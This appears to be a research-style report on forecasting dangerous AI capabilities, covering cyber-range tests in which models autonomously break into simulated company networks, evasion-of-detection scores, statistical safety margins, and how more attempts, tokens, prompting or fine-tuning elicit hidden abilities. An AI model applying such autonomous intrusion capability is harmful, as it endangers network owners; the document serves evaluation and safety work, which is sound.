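Time horizons also average over tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a particular attack takes an expert two hours, a model with a two-hour horizon may therefore already carry it out reliably or may fail every time, rather than succeed about half the time. The horizon can keep rising smoothly while the model goes from always failing at the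 attack to reliably carrying it out.

Domains differ even more. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in the domains it checked. At seven months per doubling, a domain that lags by a factor of 100 is almost four years behind. If companies then concentrated on that domain, it could catch up much faster than we would predict from its past trend or the general index.

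## Simulated network attacks: from no successes to success in every run

The skills measured in the cases so far were harmless in themselves, such as adding numbers or answering exam questions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures a dangerous skill, breaking into a company's computer network without human help. On its hardest test, an OpenAI model released in July 2026 failed every time, and two later ones succeeded every time.

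### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Many tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag challenges, which test specific skills in isolation by having a model exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A *cyber range* is a whole simulated network. The model gets a goal and has to plan an attack, carry out many steps across several machines and recover when a step fails.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers planted a 32-step route from first exploration to control of the whole network, and estimate that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint, or saved copy, of the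 model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to the news site The Decoder.

The institute predicted in the same evaluation that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it then built harder ones. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to find out whether a model could discover a path by itself in a network that had been through a security design review. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

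Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen any model do in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

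### What the conditions leave out

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe what the models can do and not what a member of the public could get them to do. That is the right measurement for a capability curve. The test also differed from a real attack in three other ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding.
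- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as an intruder who already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

The lack of defenders may have made the curve steeper. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short exercises. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. An attack can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. If those evasion scores carried over to a network with a security team that stopped every intruder it noticed, GPT-6 Astra would get through in at most about half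 its attempts, and the jump would be much smaller.

The foothold could have had a similar effect, because the models did not have to break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. It also describes the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities, so these conditions don't prove that the models would fail at a harder version.

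### What the counts establish

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this range, so its true success rate is above 78% with 95% confidence. A model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which gives a lower bound of 76%. Thesis9 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt but does not give the number of attempts. Twelve failures would put its true rate below 22% at the same confidence level, while five would put it only below 45%.

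If GPT-5.6 Sol made 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was therefore at least about 54 percentage points higher. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference. If the two models had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that all 11 successes came from GPT-6 Astra would be about 1 in 1.35 million. If GPT-5.6 Sol made only five attempts, the chance would be 1 in 4,368.

The counts don't quite establish a jump from chance level to above 90%, which Shah and colleagues found almost never happens in one step of scaling. A developer would need 29 successes in a row to show a rate above 90% with the same confidence. If the two Astra models have the same success rate, their 23 combined successes put it above 88%.

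All these runs also used a single network, so the bounds measure how reliably a model solves Zero Energy and provide little evidence about other networks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at some two-hour tasks and always failed at others, and networks may differ in the same way. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The average score across many networks would probably have risen less abruptly than the score on this one.

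### How comparable the models are

Part of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may come from comparing a cheaper model with a flagship, since Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, and it rates both GPT-6.2 models, Sol and Astra, one level higher, as Critical, the top level in its framework. The Sol line made that move between July and November, which suggests that the product line does not explain the whole difference.

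A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The institute says its results support the rating for both Astra models.

Thesis9 describes the setup error as affecting the tested models generally, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start. Its budget is a more serious concern, since the institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A spending limit could have made smooth progress look like a jump. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range for about two fifths of GPT-6 Astra's median cost. If GPT-5.6 Sol lagged GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, it would have needed about $1,100 and 118 hours for a typical solution. With a limit below that, it would have failed most or all of its runs, even though the cost of an attack was falling at a steady rate.

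### The margin after GPT-5.6 Sol's failures

Suppose the danger threshold is a 50% success rate on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 12 times. Its true rate is at most 22%, which is 28 points below the threshold. An evaluator needs a Lipschitz constant L to convert that gap into a safety margin, but can't estimate a slope from a single score. Including older and weaker models would probably have added only more scores of zero, which would give a slope of zero and therefore an infinite margin.

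The evaluator could have taken a slope from The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of its 10 attempts, and the April version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10, a rise of 60 percentage points in about two months, or 30 points a month. With this slope as the bound, the margin is 28/30 of a month, or about four weeks. Because GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, the margin would have run out by the end of August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

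The borrowed bound would therefore have correctly given no assurance about Astra. But the evaluator would have had little reason to trust it, since it came from another company's models on an easier range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones, but as Thesis9 notes, the institute can't quantify the difference. The same method would also have failed a few months earlier, before Mythos Preview, because every model's completion rate on The Last Ones was zero and so the steepest slope on record was also zero.

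Compute is no easier to use as the input axis here, because outsiders don't know how much more of it GPT-6 Astra took than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the earlier example, a sixfold buffer implied a slope of at most 38.5 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. A 54-point rise would stay within that limit only if GPT-6 Astra had at least about 25 times the effective compute of GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a company set a lower danger threshold, such as a 10% success rate, 12 failures would not be enough to certify even the tested model, because its true success rate could be 22%.

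Nobody could have known whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed because the model was weak or because the network was strong, since no one had planted a route and one might not have existed. The first success settled that question, but by then the dangerous model already existed. The warning would also have come late. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, so if the institute started it after a model completed The Last Ones in April, it was not ready until about September. OpenAI had already reported preliminary results for Astra in August.

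### Partial progress

The Last Ones is scored by the number of steps completed as well as by pass or fail. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps (50%). Mythos Preview, in its first test, finished the attack in 30% of runs and completed an average of 22 steps (69%). An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would have missed that Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps.

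The step count gives a better warning if one also converts the threshold, as with the ten-step attack discussed earlier. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed 16 on average before failing would finish the whole attack about 22% of the time. By that estimate, Opus 4.6 was already close to being able to take over the network. A model with that success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

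The steps were probably not equally hard, though. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in ten attempts, so its other seven runs averaged about 17.7, barely further than Opus 4.6 got. This pattern suggests one or more hard steps around the middle of the route, with manageable steps after that. The average number of steps is then misleading in the same way as the average over random seeds, because the typical run either stops well short of that average or completes every step.

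A range without a planted route is harder to grade because its designers can't list the steps beforehand. The best signs of partial progress for GPT-5.6 Sol come from other tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once and found and exploited previously unknown flaws in several real systems. It also solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard short exercises at least once, but only 19 of 197 challenges in a harder set.

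These results gave a warning that the score of zero on Zero Energy did not, because they showed that GPT-5.6 Sol could already do much of what an attack requires. It lacked either reliability or some rarer skill. On Irregular's short network exercises, its average success was 94%, against 100% for GPT-6 Astra. That 6-point gain can matter a lot in a long attack, since ten independent steps at 94% all succeed only 54% of the time. The short exercises thus support the idea of a steep stretch in a smooth curve. But they could not have shown where the steep stretch ended, because scores on them were already near the maximum.

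Pass-or-fail scores also can't show further progress once a model succeeds in every run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was just over a third of GPT-6 Astra's.

### The trend in shorter tasks

The institute also measures time horizons for hacking tasks, much as METR does for software tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

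Both estimates describe smooth exponential growth, but they give very different margins. If a dangerous task is eight times as long as those a model can handle, three doublings remain. An analyst using the November estimate as the bound would have had a margin of 24 months. With the February estimate, made only three months later, the margin would have been 14 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this is the start of a faster trend. The two results could instead be one-off gains, and an analyst needs to know which they are to estimate the Lipschitz constant L. Thesis9 reports that the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

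A study by Lyptus Research found a similar acceleration. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models at the time, including Opus 4.6, succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. At 5.7 months per doubling, models would reach 20-hour tasks, the length of The Last Ones, around the middle of 2027. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts more than a year before that date.

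The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Lyptus gave models 2 million tokens per task and the AI Security Institute allowed 100 million on its range. Models may also improve at different rates on short tasks and ranges. The institute found that one model with downloadable weights did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only as well as Opus 4.5, released three months before Opus 4.6, on the ranges. A trend fitted to short tasks can therefore forecast the general pace of progress without bounding a model's performance on a range.

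### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, which had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

This is good evidence of a real jump in the ability to exploit known flaws, because it does not depend on a single pass-or-fail test. But it is not fully independent of the range results, since Epoch AI included the institute's ranges in the index, scored by the share of steps completed. Mythos Preview's gains on those ranges were among its largest on any test in the index.

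If an analyst used the slope of the trend line as L, a model 7 months ahead of trend would use up 7 months of safety margin at once, more than twice the three-month buffer in Google DeepMind's original policy. A one-year margin would have covered the central estimate, but not the top of the confidence interval.

Some of the gain came late in the development of a single model. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 and that the version released in April was much stronger. The difference had not shown up on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. On The Last Ones alone, the rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 could easily be luck, since the later of two equally good checkpoints would lead by at least that much about 18% of the time.

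Whether Mythos Preview broke a trend also depends on whether capability is plotted against time or model size. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that it did not, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. If so, capability rose steeply over time because model size did, and it may have risen fairly regularly with size. A developer who knows the size of its next model could then use the curve against size to plan, though outsiders who have only dates would still see a jump.

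The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. Companies used Mythos Preview to search their own software, and the number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search, since Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, heavily checked software that several AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The rise in reported flaws may therefore reflect a greater search effort.

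## Elicitation effort: what more attempts, prompting and fine-tuning reveal

GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more tokens or a different prompt, without any change to its weights. A finished model's capability is therefore a function of elicitation effort, which people can keep increasing for as long as they have access to the model.

Users can increase the amount of elicitation, for example by making a thousand attempts instead of ten or allowing the model fifty million tokens instead of one million. They can also try a new method, such as a better prompt, a tool or a fine-tuning recipe. One can prove a smoothness bound for repeated attempts before running any tests, but nobody has a comparable bound for new methods.

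### A bound known before the first test

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Substituting u = −k·ln(1 − p) turns the formula into S = 1 − e^(−u). Because u is proportional to k, the slope of S against the natural logarithm of k is u·e^(−u), which peaks at 1/e, or about 0.37, when u = 1. The Lipschitz constant L is therefore 1/e for every task and model, whatever p is.

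In the units used for compute, this is a slope of 85 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. The curve is that steep only briefly, so the chance of success rises by at most 70 points over a tenfold increase and at most 25 points over a doubling. A task with p = 0.001 gives these values.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Slope against ln k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
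| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.001 |

Estimating L from the first ten attempts would give 0.01, which is 37 times too small. The formula gives the right constant because it is derived from probability theory, not from the scores. A smaller p moves the curve to the right without making it steeper.

The same limit holds for an average over many tasks with different values of p, because an average of curves can't be steeper than the steepest of them. Suppose the average is 9.5% at 100 attempts and the danger threshold is 50%. The margin is (0.5 − 0.095)/0.37 = 1.1 units of ln k, a factor of 3, so the developer can be sure that the average stays below 50% up to 300 attempts. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a tighter limit. It implies that the average for a mix of tasks never rises faster than it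 would if all the tasks had the same p, so it cannot reach 50% before attempt 693.

The bound needs three conditions:

- The method stays fixed. A better prompt changes p.
- The attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p along the way.
- Someone can recognize a success. A program that passes its tests is easy to pick out of a thousand, but a correct recipe among 999 wrong ones may be useless to a person who can't tell which it is.

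Software problems meet the last condition well, because tests can check the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repeated attempts at fixing the software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The solve rate therefore rose by an average of about 7 percentage points per unit of ln k, a fifth of the maximum slope. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. The real curve is flatter because some issues are much harder than others.

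Knowing L does not help much if every test attempt fails. After 100 failures and no successes, the success rate per attempt, p, could still be as high as 3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker's chance of at least one success would pass 50% on the 24th attempt. In general, a test with n failures and no successes can rule out a 50% chance of success, at the same confidence, for only about 0.23n attempts. To cover 1,000 attempts by an attacker, a developer would need about 4,300 failures and no successes.

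### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

One way around this problem is to measure p directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so a tester can calculate that a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for it to appear. This is the starting point for Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, who wanted to predict what a model will do over many thousands of queries from a test with a few hundred. Their method has three steps:

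1. For each test query, calculate the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful output.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, and fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

A straight line on these axes means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It would fall by another third to 6.1 at 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and by another third to 4.1 at 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7%.

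Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the riskiest ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

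They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any answer containing a key piece of information as a success. They had to estimate each probability by sampling 100 or more answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

These are useful forecasts, but they are weaker than the bound. Even multiplied by ten, they could have been too low in up to 14% of the 900-query cases. The straight line is an assumption from extreme-value theory, which one of the earlier methods also used to estimate L. The forecast and the bound do complement each other, though. The chance that n random queries include one above a given level of risk also has the form 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the share of such queries. The bound therefore limits its rise to at most 0.37 per unit of ln n, and the forecast estimates where the rise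 will come.

Both require that the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the source changes, and they point out that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. A new style of attack is a new method, so the line fitted to the old queries does not apply to it.

### Larger token budgets

An evaluator can also let each attempt run longer. With more tokens, a model can explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect on benchmarks in several fields. For five of these, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It compared their scores at the largest token budget evaluators typically use with their scores at a still larger one.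 The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
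| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by just 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain was almost as large as on FrontierMath. Results also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the standard deviation was 11 points, nearly as large as the average gain, and the test used only 12 problems.

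The models could revise and resubmit their answers, and in half the runs they got feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. That fits the condition that someone must be able to recognize a success.

All these slopes are far below 85 points per tenfold increase, but no theorem guarantees that they will stay there, because tokens within one attempt do not act like independent attempts. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so four separate attempts of 25 million tokens each would have failed. With 100 million tokens in a single attempt, the later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. Independent attempts could account for a rise of at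 most 42 points between 30 and 100 million tokens, and the observed rise was 60. Ten runs are too few to determine the exact slope, but anyone who estimated L from budgets below 30 million tokens would see only failures and underestimate it.

The average score over many tasks rises more evenly than the score on a single task, since each task needs a different amount of work. On AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run at 50 million cost about $10 on average, so an evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens can miss abilities that an attacker could easily afford.

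Time horizons depend on the token budget too. AISI had estimated the 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the limit to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the old rate. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, and raising the bound on the slope by 60% shortens the safety margin by three eighths.

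In other evaluations, more tokens didn't always help much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget brought one model negligible gains on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on a second security benchmark, BOTS v1, while using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models.

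Differences between models explain part of this disagreement. AISI writes that until about November 2025 extra budget rarely changed results, because models lost track of long tasks, and that newer models use it much better. An evaluator who had measured the token curve on an older model would have found it nearly flat and concluded that small budgets were enough. Evaluators have to run each new model at large budgets to learn how steep its curve is. This is affordable at $10 a run, so the amount of effort is the easier part of elicitation to handle. A developer can test with more tokens than any likely attacker would buy, and then doesn't need to extrapolate to larger budgets.

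### Working step by step

A developer can't test a model with a method that nobody has invented yet. Working step by step was once such a method, and it produced the jump in adding large numbers mentioned earlier. Bengio and colleagues attribute the jump to prompting, but the addition result in one of the papers they cite, by Wei and colleagues, comes from an experiment that also fine-tuned the models.

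In that experiment, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (*Show Your Work*, 2021) fine-tuned language models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. One group of models learned to give the answer directly. The other learned to write out the long addition first in a "scratchpad", digit by digit, with each carry. Even the largest model failed without the scratchpad, but models above a critical size succeeded with it. They could also add many nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any they had seen in training.

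Wei and colleagues put the critical size for addition with a scratchpad at about 40 million parameters and 8.9 × 10¹⁹ training operations. GPT-3 needed about 3,500 times as many operations before it could add four- and five-digit numbers without writing out the steps. This comparison is rough because the models came from different families and GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on sums. But among Nye and colleagues' own models, addition without the scratchpad still failed at at least 25 times the size at which it succeeded with it.

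Prompting alone can have a similar effect. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) left the weights of OpenAI's Codex model unchanged and varied only the three worked examples in the prompt. The examples had answers of up to five digits, and the test sums had answers of up to 19. With ordinary examples, the model got 9.5% of the 19-digit sums right. With examples that spelled out every operation and the rule for carrying, it got 90.5%. The same approach raised accuracy on multiplication from 5.5% to 79.7%.

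The details of the prompt mattered in ways that are hard to guess. When Zhou and colleagues used the scratchpad format as a prompt, without fine-tuning, the model did extremely badly. They suggest that the format was strict enough to stop the model from recalling memorized sums but too vague to teach it the rule. When they put wrong digits into their best prompt, errors in a few steps did little harm, but an error in every step cut accuracy to almost zero.

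### Why a method has no distance from the last one

The Lipschitz condition requires a distance between any two points. For attempts and tokens, this can be measured as the difference between the logarithms of the two amounts. There is no obvious distance between an ordinary prompt and Zhou and colleagues' prompt.

If distance is the number of characters that differ between prompts, L would have to be enormous, because changing one digit in each step of the best prompt took the score from near the top of the scale to near zero. The margin would then cover only trivial edits. A character count also can't measure how far a prompt is from a web browser or a fine-tuning run.

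Another option is to set the distance between any two methods to one unit. The Lipschitz condition then holds with L = 100, since no score can change by more than 100 points. For a model that scores 20 when the danger threshold is 50, the margin is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3 units. Every untested method is one unit away, so the safe set contains only the methods already tested.

One could also define the distance between two elicitation methods as the difference in the scores they produce. The Lipschitz constant L is then 1, but calculating the distance to a new method requires testing it, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. A Gaussian process has the same difficulty, because its kernel must specify how strongly the scores under two methods are related.

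Research effort looks like a more promising axis, and the approximate continuity assumption includes it as an input. Progress per researcher-year may be fairly even across a whole field, but a month of work on one model and one skill may produce nothing or a prompt that adds 81 points to the score. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues write that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a model can't perform a dangerous task.

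### Fine-tuning small models to forecast large ones

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability before ordinary prompting does, which suggests a way to forecast when prompting will too. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine start with models that do no better than guessing and try to predict how much more pretraining it will take for prompted models to beat chance.

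They use Du and colleagues' kinked curve, in which scores start to climb once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, here called E. Fine-tuning on a task moves the kink to a higher loss, so weaker models show the ability. More fine-tuning examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fine-tune models on different numbers of examples, D, and fit the formula

E(D) = a·(ln D)^α + C.

Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which prompted models should begin to succeed.

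To test the method, they fitted the formula to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, a public language model. They then checked its forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, counting a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. Forecasts based on all the saved copies succeeded on all four tasks. They then withheld the more advanced copies to see how far ahead the method could forecast.

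| Task | Farthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9× |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9× |

Forecasts from still earlier copies failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones also narrowly missed. The two longer forecasting ranges are close to the fourfold interval at which Anthropic once tested its models. On the other two tasks, a developer testing at that interval would have had no reliable warning.

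A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also cover a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that all three versions of the model failed. They predicted that the ability would emerge at 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter version, and estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, 4.6 times as many. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats is somewhat less than a factor of three in model size, not much smaller than the distances in the table. The conversion would be different for smaller models, where loss falls faster with size.

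The 90% range for APPS runs from 250 to 500 billion parameters. The lower end could serve as a safety margin, since a developer who trusted it could train a model about 3.6 times as large as the biggest LLaMA 2 and expect it to still fail. This margin needs no Lipschitz constant, because it comes from an estimate of where the flat part of the curve ends. But developers can learn how often such ranges are right only from experience, and checking this one would require training a larger model on the same data.

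The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the method alongside others that predict scores from pretraining loss. Howe's later forecasts do not test this method because they rely on a known component inside the network. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, and that their forecasts may not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method.

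The forecast applies to models that people only prompt. If a small model succeeds after fine-tuning, anyone who can fine-tune it can already use the ability. If that includes outsiders, models reach the danger threshold earlier than predicted, and the developer should apply the threshold to the fine-tuned score.

### A reserve for future methods

Developers can reply that they do not need a distance between methods if they know roughly how much new methods tend to add. They can set aside part of the safety margin for gains made after testing, as the early company policies did with their buffers for progress in elicitation.

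Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the size of such gains. They reviewed published improvements in prompting, tool use, fine-tuning data, the software around a model and methods for choosing the best of several answers. For each, they estimated how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

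This measure places a method on the compute axis, so it gives a distance for methods that someone has already tested. It also shows how much of the safety margin to reserve for elicitation. In the first worked example, with L = 15 points per tenfold increase, the developer had a 100-fold margin. Reserving a factor of 20 for elicitation leaves a factor of 5 for training a larger model. Anthropic's original buffer was a factor of 6. A fivefold gain from elicitation would have left a factor of 1.2, and a twentyfold gain would have overshot the threshold by a factor of more than three. Two methods that each give a fivefold gain could together give up to a 25-fold gain if their effects do not overlap.

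A reserve of this size is sensible and much better than none, but it is not a bound, because it rests on past gains, which vary greatly in size by task. The scratchpad's rough factor of 3,500 on addition is far outside the range Davidson and colleagues report for most methods. A developer worried about one dangerous skill needs to know the largest gain a method could bring to that skill, and a survey of benchmark improvements can't provide that. The estimate also dates from 2023, before models could make good use of tens of millions of tokens.

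The reserve has to last as long as people can use the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it when a new method appears and restrict access if the result is bad. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can apply any method researchers discover later.
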